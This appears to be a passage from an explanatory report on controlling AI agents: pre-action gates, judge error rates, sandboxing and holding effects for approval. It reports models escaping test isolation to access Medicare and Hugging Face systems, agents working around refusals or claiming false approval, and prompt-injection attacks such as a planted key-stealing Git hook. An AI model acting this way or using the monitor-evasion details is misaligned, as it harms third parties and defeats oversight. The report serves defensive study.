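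These results need some caution because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the researchers haven't yet measured whether people would agree with it. They did compare its judgments with existing human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of these, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. The two labels are defined slightly differently, so the researchers weren't aiming for perfect agreement.

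The study includes only failed runs. An agent that noticed and corrected its mistake would often have completed its task, so its run would not be included. The study therefore can't show how often detection leads to a successful correction. It does show that many failed runs contained a warning that someone could have used. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they haven't rerun the systems with such a judge.

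Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about recovering from payments or emails.

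Under the timing rule, the firm should therefore count response time until someone has corrected the cause, not just until the agent tries something different. Otherwise, the agent may repeat the action that a person has just undone.

### Two incidents that took weeks to come out

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how long each delay can be when agents act on other organisations' systems. The first involved a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The second involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and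 broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| Stage | Medicare website | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 19 June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI discovers its models' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| The affected organisation knows of the problem | 11 September | By 16 July |
| First public disclosure | 24 September, by the prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role | 24 September | 21 July |

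The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament. Accounts based on American time put the access on 18 June. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, while the tabled documents show that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August.

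OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare access, and found it only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review earlier runs. It took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. The email went to a public address for security tips, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes.

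The agency's own monitoring didn't help. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

The notification was also less alarming than OpenAI's later account. Information Age reports that the September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's later statement, which includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. An organisation can make stolen credentials useless by changing them, but it has less reason to hurry if it believes they are safe.

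The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records, and Australian officials said the website holds only aggregate statistics. The agency can delete the files that the model wrote to its server and repair the weakness, but it can't undo the fact that the model read non-public files, however quickly someone reports it.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models within about a week, but it had noticed warning signs before the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models leaving their isolated test environment in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and let the evaluation continue. The problem was the response more than the detection. OpenAI also states in its technical report that the safeguards in its public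 products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its models were behind it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) dates Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July and OpenAI's to 21 July.

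These two incidents show that a company with considerable expertise can miss its own agents' actions for weeks, and that a warning may sit unread. They can't establish how long detection usually takes, because both happened during internal work without all the safeguards of a public product, and incidents caught within minutes rarely make the news.

They also show the operator being held accountable. OpenAI apologised and added network restrictions and monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. Public pressure may well make another incident less likely, but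 the network restrictions came too late to protect the Medicare files.

A firm can measure its own delays before it relies on detection. On a Friday evening, someone could make a harmless test payment that breaks a rule, without warning the staff on duty. The firm then records when the monitor raises the alarm, when a person reads it and when the money is back. It should also send a test report to the address that outsiders would use, because they may be the first to notice a real violation.

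## Block the action before it runs, and count the errors

The firm needs a gate that checks an action before it runs if the action fails the timing rule, such as a transfer at 3 pm or a public post with a salary list. The gate can let a violating action through (a miss) or block a compliant one (a false block). The firm can easily reduce either error rate by letting the other rise, so it has to count both to know whether the gate works.

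### One email, step by step

Suppose the office agent proposes an email to Harbour Print. The email has the June account statement attached and says that Maria in accounts is off sick, so questions should go to her colleague. The firm has four rules for email: nothing goes out after the user has revoked access, a manager checks every file before it goes to an outsider, no personal data goes to outsiders, and the agent files a copy of everything it sends.

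1. The mail tool passes the recipient, text and attachment to the gate and waits.
2. The gate looks up the history: whether the user has revoked access, and which files a manager has checked.
3. The gate evaluates the rules that a program can decide. The manager has checked the May statement but not the June one, so the gate refuses the email and names the missing check.
4. The manager checks the June statement and the agent proposes the email again. The fixed rules now allow it, so the gate passes the text to a judge, because no program can decide exactly whether the remark about Maria counts as personal data.
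5. The judge returns a risk score of 0.6. The firm has set the gate to allow scores below 0.2, refuse scores above 0.8 and ask a person about the rest, so the manager gets the email, deletes the remark and approves what remains.

The edited email is a new action, so it has to go through the gate again. Ferrando's proof of prevention covers only allowing and blocking actions, not replacing them.

In the second step, the evidence must concern the exact file, just as an approval for one incident must not cover another in Ferrando's experiment. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same requirement. Looking up one charge doesn't count as evidence for refunding another, even if the amounts are the same.

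### Rules over the whole run

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a system that handles the second and third steps. VIGIL turns every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and an output. Its rules describe which events may occur and in what order. For example, a rule can forbid an event altogether, allow it only after another event, or require another event to follow it. A rule can also require two events to involve the same value, which the file check needs. For every event $e$:

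$$\text{send}(e) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{e' \prec e} \big(\text{check}(e') \wedge \text{file}(e') = \text{attachment}(e)\big)$$

In words, if $e$ sends a file to an outsider, some earlier event $e'$ must be a check of that file. VIGIL gives the recorded events, the proposed email and the rule to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Here they can't, because the record contains no check of the June statement. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the record, which identifies the email as the step that violates the rule.

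VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before the call runs. It checks open obligations, such as filing a copy, only when the run ends, so it works as a monitor for the fourth rule.

VIGIL treats its record as complete, so it handles an unlogged event as if it never happened. It therefore blocks a permitted email when a check wasn't logged, and allows a forbidden one when a revocation wasn't logged.

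Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. It caught 69 of the violations and raised a false alarm on eight of the clean runs. Two systems that mostly judge one call at a time caught 34 and 40 violations, and a language model that read each whole run caught 48. The test measured how well VIGIL recognises violations, but because the runs were recorded, it could not show what an agent does after a refusal.

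VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. A language model took about four of those seconds to translate the written rules into VIGIL's notation. A firm could do this translation once and store the result. The solver took 0.27 seconds.

The errors came from the solver's inputs. In one missed violation, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but VIGIL's record showed only that the agent had started the script. In one false alarm, the written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single meeting. A firm that uses such a system should therefore have a person read the translated rules.

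### The best trade a judge can offer

The judge in the fourth step gives a score, and the firm chooses the score at which the gate blocks. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless emails. Ray's second theorem shows that the false-block rate has a minimum, which depends on the information the gate has before the action and the miss rate the firm will tolerate.

The theorem applies a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best rule ranks emails by a likelihood ratio,

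$$\Lambda(I) = \frac{P(I \mid \text{violating})}{P(I \mid \text{compliant})},$$

where $I$ is the information the gate has about an email, and blocks those with the highest ratios. If a rule blocked some emails with a low ratio and allowed others with a high one, swapping them would catch more violations for the same number of false blocks.

Ray uses a simulated judge whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for compliant actions and on 2.5 for violating ones. Three points on its frontier are:

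| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.17) | 1% | 43% |
| Middle (1.22) | 10% | 11% |
| Lenient (1.66) | 20% | 5% |

The firm can choose any of these settings, but no rule that uses only this judge's score can miss as few violations as the strict setting while wrongly blocking as few actions as the lenient one. Adding software around the judge doesn't help if that software has no other information.

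The theorem limits what any judge can achieve with the information it has, but a particular judge may fall well short of that limit, so the theorem doesn't imply that today's judges are as good as they can be. A second model that reads the email itself may also do better, because it has more information than the first model's score.

Ray tested judges on 123 pairs of identical tool calls and found that detection depends heavily on both the judge and the information it sees. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the call can't tell the two apart. When Ray included the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs, while a judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same score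 in the other 108.

More information can make a real judge worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so misleading explanations can't cause it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem, which concerns a judge that makes the best possible use of its information.

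The classifier also has two stages, which give two real operating points. The first is fast and errs on the side of blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, using the same input but reasoning at length. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Because the 17% is based on only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

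In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Error rates also depend on which actions the testers choose. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that varied how specific the requests were and how much damage the actions could do. Of 142 actions that should have been blocked, 115 went through, a miss rate of 81%. This is partly because 93 of the test's 253 actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70% of the violations it did receive. These figures are secondhand, and a language model did most of the labelling, but they are a good reason for a firm to test a gate on its own agent's actions before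 relying on a published rate.

### Twenty attempts

A small miss rate adds up when an agent keeps trying. If each violating attempt has an independent chance $\beta$ of getting past the gate, the chance that at least one of $H$ attempts does so is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H.$$

If a check misses 10% of violations and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The risk is lower for most agents because most of the actions they propose are harmless. If each of 20 proposed actions has a 5% chance of being a violation, the chance that at least one violation gets through at the same miss rate is about 10%.

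If the firm wants to keep the risk at 5% even over 20 violating attempts, the gate may miss only about 0.26% of them. For Ray's simulated judge, that means refusing about 62% of harmless emails.

Setting the threshold also takes many examples. One method that Ray analyses uses the judge's scores on known violations. It needs at least 19 violations to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on average, and with fewer it blocks everything. In Ray's test of 23 judges, this happened to every judge at the 5% target. If the firm splits a 5% risk evenly over 20 steps, it needs 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this increase but requires recorded runs that resemble future ones.

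### What the agent does after a refusal

The 88% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent, which is unlikely once an agent reacts to being blocked. If the agent proposes the same email 20 times and the judge always gives the same text the same score, either every attempt passes or none does, and the risk stays at 10%. But if the agent rewords the email after each refusal, it may find a version that the judge accepts.

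Ray added a short note to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already given approval, but left the task it described unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Even an agent that isn't hostile may claim to have approval after a refusal that mentions approval is missing.

Limiting retries makes it less likely that a violation gets through. If a check misses 10% of violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% in three independent attempts and 88% in 20. Anthropic's agent stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

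Refusals also make it hard to predict a gate's performance from old logs. Suppose that when a gate refuses a risky email, agent A gives up, while agent B puts the same text in a shared document. Logs recorded without a gate contain no refusals, so the two agents look identical in them. Ray uses this to prove that if both kinds of agent are possible, no quantity of ungated logs and judge scores can establish how many harmless actions a gate must block to prevent every violation.

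The firm therefore has to run the agent with the gate switched on. Ray did this with a small language model on AgentDojo, using 949 runs for each condition:

| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 45 | 25% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24% |

The first gate prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The second interfered much less, but it reduced attacks too little to rule out chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the second gate, and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as proof that refusals change what happens later, but some could be due to ordinary variation, and repeated runs without a gate would show how much.

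Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested agents without a gate. In 78% to 98% of cases, the agents correctly judged whether a fixed action should go ahead, wait or be blocked. When they had to investigate and act for themselves, they succeeded in 12% to 73%, depending on the agent and the type of task.

### What the gate should remember

As with the duplicate payment to the courier company, a refused email must not count as a permanent violation, or the gate will refuse every later email too. Ferrando fixes this by checking each request against what has actually happened. A separate audit monitor can record the forbidden attempt. If the firm wants one forbidden attempt to end a task, it can abort that task and leave the others running.

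Resetting the gate after each refusal would erase both the revocation of access and the running total for the daily cap, so an email it had just blocked could go out a minute later.

Dropping events from the record can have a similar effect. Suppose an approval is valid for the next six recorded events. If the firm stops recording file reads to save space, the approval lasts longer than anyone intended.

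The gate should keep a record of refused attempts, because they help predict whether the next proposal is a violation. In one of Ray's models, a blocked agent makes a second proposal that always gets the same low score. If the first proposal had a high score, the second is a violation 60% of the time. If the first had a low score, the second is a violation only 2% of the time. With the total risk limited to 5%, a gate that uses the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number. So the daily cap should count completed transfers, but the judge's input should also include what the gate has just refused.

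If a transfer times out, the firm should count it towards the cap until someone has checked whether the money has gone.

### Asking a person

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for an agent to pause before an action. If the request lacks a required detail, such as which Sarah should get a bonus, the agent should ask for it. If the agent can't confirm a fact, it should make one limited check and then hand over to a person. If nobody has authorised this particular step, it should state the consequences and ask for explicit approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised ones.

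People who approve actions also have a miss rate and a false-block rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. This high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

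Anthropic also measured misses directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

Adding a human check would have helped little in this study. Testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

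Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with the classifier, so independent tests would be valuable. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier in this study. A manager who sees three payment requests a day may well do much better than a tester who has just clicked through 50 prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

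Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point done so or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Approval requests in 2,158 recorded runs

The choice of rule affects how often a gate holds an action for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to 2,158 recorded runs from two agent benchmarks and counted the actions each rule would have held. Their session guard uses the reversibility grades, but once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

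| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Decide by whether a call reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, but it also led to nine extra requests. It held those 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak. If web visits count as ordinary reads, the guard holds 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule. Waghmare and Sufi counted only the 29 successful attacks they could link to a particular action and left out 18 others.

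The replay also involved no human decisions. "Held" means that the action would have gone to a person, who might have approved it. If approvers caught these attacks only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop about four of the 29. They would also have to answer 1.6 requests per harmless run, and such routine requests seem to make people less attentive.

### Signs of a failing gate

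Ray recommends that anyone who reports on a gate state its miss and false-block rates at the chosen threshold, the examples used to set that threshold, and whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it. A firm can look for more specific signs of trouble in its own gate:

| Sign | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gate has refused nothing for weeks | A rule never matches, or actions take another route | Send a forbidden test request by every route, including scripts |
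| After one refusal, nothing goes through | The gate counts attempts as effects | Propose a forbidden email, then a permitted one |
| The gate refuses an email and then allows it unchanged | A reset has erased history | Revoke access, then propose the same email twice |
| Misses are rare but work has slowed down | The threshold is close to blocking everything | Run a set of known harmless actions and count the refusals |
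| Refused content turns up elsewhere | The agent works around refusals | Run the same tasks with the gate on and off |
| Risky emails that pass often mention an approval | The judge accepts the agent's claims as evidence | Compare scores for emails that differ only in that claim |
| Approvers accept almost everything | The requests are harmless, or nobody reads them | Plant a dangerous request that does nothing if approved |
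| Users add broad exceptions | The gate asks too often | Count the actions that skip the gate |

The planted requests should come at busy times and late in long sessions, when approvers are most likely to miss them. A few planted requests aren't enough, just as a few test restores can't rule out duplicate payments.

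## Contain the agent and hold its effects until they are approved

A gate that decides as soon as the agent proposes an action can use only the information available at that moment. Often the decision can wait. If the agent requests a 400-euro transfer to Harbour Print and the invoice isn't due until Friday, the firm can hold the request in a queue overnight. The transfer becomes irreversible only when it leaves the queue, so the firm can still cancel it if it learns of a problem before then.

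A queue is a form of staging, and it works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Firms therefore combine staging with a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can run programs and edit files without changing anything outside. The sandbox leaves the queue as the agent's only way to affect anything outside, and the queue holds each effect until it is released. A check that needs evidence from later in the run can then prevent a violation if the evidence arrives before the effect is released.

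### Output commit in crash recovery

Long-running programs save checkpoints so they can restart from the latest one after a crash. The restart erases the program's memory of everything since that checkpoint, including any messages it sent. If another program in the same system received such a message, it can also go back to a checkpoint saved before the message arrived. But a printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues use these examples in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) to explain the output commit problem. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends the output, whatever fails afterwards.

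Suppose a cash machine deducts 100 euros from a balance in its memory, pays out the notes and crashes before it has saved the new balance. After the restart, the account shows the old balance, and the customer can withdraw the same 100 euros again. The output-commit rule requires the machine to save the deduction before it pays out the notes. This delays the output and somewhat slows the system's other work.

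Saving a full checkpoint before every output can use a lot of computing resources. A system can instead log each event that the program couldn't have predicted, such as an incoming message, and replay the log after a crash. Replay works only if the program always responds to the same events in the same way, and a language model may not. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) therefore proposes logging every model reply and tool result, so that a restarted agent reads its earlier decisions from the log instead of making new ones. This could have prevented the double payment to Bob, because the restarted agent would have resent the original payment reference.

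Output commit protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. It allows a payment to a fraudster as soon as the system has saved its records. To prevent a violation, the system also has to hold the payment until the action is approved.

### A monitor that can defer its decision

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that contains a coding agent and holds its effects until they are approved. The system's main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with three monitored channels to the outside: files in the user's working directory, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer. The monitor runs on the host computer, out of the agent's reach.

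At this boundary, tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent has written all reach the monitor as file operations or network requests. A script called "monthly report" that uploads customer files would therefore arrive as an upload. But the monitor receives a request to an address, without the name of the tool or the role of each argument, so it can't enforce every rule that a gate on tool calls could.

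KAIROS can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. For each effect, the monitor then asks:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect, such as a ban on deleting a project's history?
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
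3. May the destination receive the data that the effect carries?

The monitor refuses a forbidden effect. It releases a permitted one if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, and defers it otherwise. For example, it releases a request that carries only public data to an address the user named in the task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

Deferred effects go to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person, another program or, as in their tests, a language model. The oracle receives the task, the policy, the trace and the origin of each value, and releases or refuses the effect. It can't overturn a refusal by the policy. If the model returns no reply or an unreadable one, the monitor refuses the effect.

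What the agent can do in the meantime depends on the effect:

| Effect | Example | While the decision is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Can be staged | Writing or deleting a file | The change goes into a copy that only the agent can see |
| Can be stalled | A request whose reply only reports success | The request waits at the boundary, and the agent gets a stand-in reply |
| Must be decided at once | Fetching a web page | The agent waits until the oracle has decided |

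In the first two cases the agent continues speculatively, using results that may never become real. The monitor groups the deferred effect with later effects that may build on it, and must resolve the group before releasing any of them. If it commits the group, it applies the staged changes to the real files and sends the waiting requests. If it aborts the group, it discards both. Outsiders see no trace of an aborted effect, but the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply, so the monitor has to tell the agent that the effect didn't happen.

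The monitor works like an edit automaton, a theoretical model that can hold an action back and insert it later. Hempel and colleagues also appeal to a principle from economics, that people should postpone an irreversible decision under uncertainty for as long as waiting has no drawback. Waiting usually has some drawback for an agent, because its later steps may need the effect that the monitor is holding.

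### The planted hook

Hempel and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that sets up a code repository for a user, Alice. The agent follows a guide by Eve, an attacker. One step in the guide is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control system Git runs automatically before each commit. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a gate that blocked them all would break ordinary set-ups. But Eve's hook is designed to steal Alice's private key.

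1. The agent writes the hook. Because the hook comes from an untrusted guide, the monitor defers the write. The agent's copy of the directory now contains the hook, but Alice's own directory doesn't.
2. The agent continues with the set-up and makes a commit, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's key over the network. The policy refuses the request, so the key doesn't leave the sandbox.
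4. The oracle now has a trace that includes the attempted theft. It refuses the hook, and the monitor discards it.
5. The monitor tells the agent what it has withheld and that the rest of the task still stands. The agent may repeat a withheld effect only if the task explicitly requires it. It could therefore make the commit again if the monitor had discarded that too.

An ordinary gate with the same policy would also have stopped the theft at step 3. But if it had allowed the write at step 1, the hook would still be in Alice's directory, and it would run again the next time she made a commit herself, outside the sandbox. KAIROS avoids this because it is still holding the hook when the evidence appears.

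The method works only if the hook misbehaves during the hold. If Eve's hook did nothing until the following Monday, the trace would contain no attempted theft when the task ended, and the oracle would have to judge the hook by its text and origin. Similarly, to catch the resale of the twenty laptops, the firm would have to hold Monday's order until Thursday, so even an honest office would wait three days for its computers.

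### How well it worked

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases with an injected instruction. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the oracle. They compared KAIROS with several other defences, including Progent and CaMeL. Progent restricts tool calls with rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program in advance and restricts how untrusted data can affect it.

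| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. In the attack cases, the agent completed 69.5% of user tasks, up from 59.8%. An agent that follows an injected instruction often abandons the user's task, and the monitor sends it a notice to continue.

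The researchers also tried a strict version that refused everything KAIROS would have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks as the full system but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, half as many. This is good evidence that a gate shouldn't refuse every effect it can't confirm is safe. It is weaker evidence for holding effects, because the strict version lacked both the hold and the oracle. An oracle that had to decide on each effect immediately might have allowed many of the same tasks to be completed.

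The benchmark doesn't test the situation in the hook example either. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that no existing benchmark builds an attack from steps that each look legitimate, the kind of attack where later evidence should help most. AgentDojo also simulates its tools, so the researchers connected KAIROS through an adapter instead of running the agent in the virtual machine. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences, such as 85.1% versus 82.7%, may be due to chance.

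Holding effects caused more trouble in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks where the agent must work out its next steps as it goes. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with a published figure of 37.8% for an undefended agent, and the share of ordinary tasks completed barely changed. But in the attack cases the agent completed only 37.1% of user tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence, because later steps depended on effects that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

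A release covers only one effect, which is part of the problem. If the oracle lets the agent write to an address that came from an email, the monitor still defers the next message to that address. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting one release cover later effects that use the same value and go to the same destination. This would save time, but one mistaken release would then let through a series of effects.

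A third benchmark, AutoDojo, has a language model rewrite each injected instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. These adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with a published 52.4% for an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacking model had only the outcome of each attempt to work from, so an attacker who knew how the oracle worked could well do better.

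The oracle's workload was small. In harmless runs on AgentDojo, the policy released 83% of effects without the oracle, which refused only one of the effects it received. The oracle's calls increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, by 18% in harmless runs and by 34% under attack. The boundary added about two milliseconds to a file operation and one to a network request. A human oracle would take far longer, and the agent would have to do more work based on effects that might still be refused.

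### Effects that cannot be staged

A stand-in reply works only if the agent can continue without the real one. "Accepted" may be enough after a message to a colleague, but not after a hotel booking if the agent has to send the booking number to a client, because the stand-in doesn't contain the real number. KAIROS would have to resolve the booking before the message to the client could be sent.

The prototype classifies web requests by their method. It decides whether to allow GET requests, which normally fetch something, before they leave, and it can hold requests whose methods normally change something. The method is only a rough guide, since some services use those other methods for searches. An agent that searched such a service during a hold could receive a stand-in reply instead of the results.

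Reading can also disclose information. If the agent searches the web for a customer's name together with a diagnosis, the search company has both as soon as the request arrives. Discarding the results doesn't undo the disclosure, so the firm has to check the query before the agent sends it. KAIROS searches each effect for text from sensitive sources, but it misses values the agent has translated or encoded. Hempel and colleagues therefore guarantee only that no effect leaves without a release, not that every release is correct.

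KAIROS also excludes some disclosures from its guarantee. The virtual machine needs a connection to the company that runs the language model, and KAIROS treats this connection as internal, so it logs what the agent sends there but doesn't hold it. If the firm isn't allowed to share medical records with that company, it has to keep them out of the agent's reach or run the model inside the sandbox. KAIROS doesn't check the agent's final answer to the user either.

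Many outside services accept a request either completely or not at all. The firm can hold its request until a manager approves it, but the hold doesn't reserve anything. While the manager considers a flight, the last seat may go to someone else, or the price may rise. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes that the effects of an agent's task become visible only once every required step has passed validation. Where outside services don't support this, the proposal falls back on compensation, whose limits still apply. Sun and colleagues built a data analysis system in which an agent can discard failed attempts without affecting anyone. It performed 10.6% better than existing agents, but this figure reflects the quality of the analyses, not how well the method prevents harm.

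Whether an action's effects can be held for approval can depend on how the agent carries it out. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) classifies a file edit as reversible if it goes through a buffer that the software can roll back. If the edit bypasses the buffer or changes a remote file that the software can't restore, it counts as irreversible and needs approval.

### Try, confirm, cancel

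A service can make it easier to hold an agent's effects by accepting provisional requests. In a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, the client asks the service to reserve something. The reservation becomes final only if the client confirms it, and the client can cancel it until then. Mraz and colleagues recommend that services for agents work this way by default, or else offer a way to compensate for completed actions.

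The trip with a flight, a hotel and a car shows the difference. When the agent booked each item outright and no car was available, the hotel refused to cancel and the traveller lost 300 euros. With provisional bookings, the same failure costs nothing:

| Request | Flight | Hotel | Car | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the flight | reserved | none | none | 0 |
| Try the hotel | reserved | reserved | none | 0 |
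| Try the car | reserved | reserved | unavailable | 0 |
| Cancel the hotel | reserved | released | unavailable | 0 |
| Cancel the flight | released | released | unavailable | 0 |

The hotel can't refuse this time, because it agreed to free cancellation when it accepted the reservation. The agent also learned that the flight and the hotel were available, which it couldn't have done by holding the requests in its own queue.

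If a car is available, the agent still has to confirm three separate bookings, and one of them may fail. Services don't keep reservations forever. Suppose that once the car is reserved, the airline's reservation has 60 minutes left, the hotel's 30 and the car company's 90. If the manager approves the trip after 40 minutes, the agent can confirm the flight and the car, but the hotel has already released the room. To avoid this, the decision and all the confirmations must finish before the first reservation expires:

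$$t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{confirm}} \le \min_i E_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the time left on reservation $i$ when the last reservation succeeds. In this example, the manager has less than 30 minutes. If the firm can't guarantee an answer in that time, it should get approval for a price range in advance or ask for longer reservations. Each service must also recognise a repeated confirmation, so that an agent can safely retry if it gets no reply.

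While an agent holds a reservation on a seat, nobody else can buy it, and an agent that compares ten itineraries might block ten seats. Mraz and colleagues point out that most services expect human customers, who send few requests and intend to complete most of them. Agents send many requests in parallel and abandon a large share of them. A service could limit the damage by setting a time limit after which it automatically cancels unconfirmed requests, but too short a limit would also interrupt legitimate work that takes hours. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long the limit should be.

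Mraz and colleagues also propose that services let an orchestrator, the program that coordinates several agents, link all the effects of one task to a single identifier and reverse them together. Each operation would have a label showing whether it only reads data, whether the agent can safely repeat it and how to undo it. They haven't tested these proposals, which are for future services.

Even widespread support for provisional requests wouldn't protect a salary list, because reading it can't be undone. A mail server can delay a message for ten minutes, but the delay is still a queue on the sender's side, and the message can't be recalled once it leaves the queue.

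### What can change during the hold

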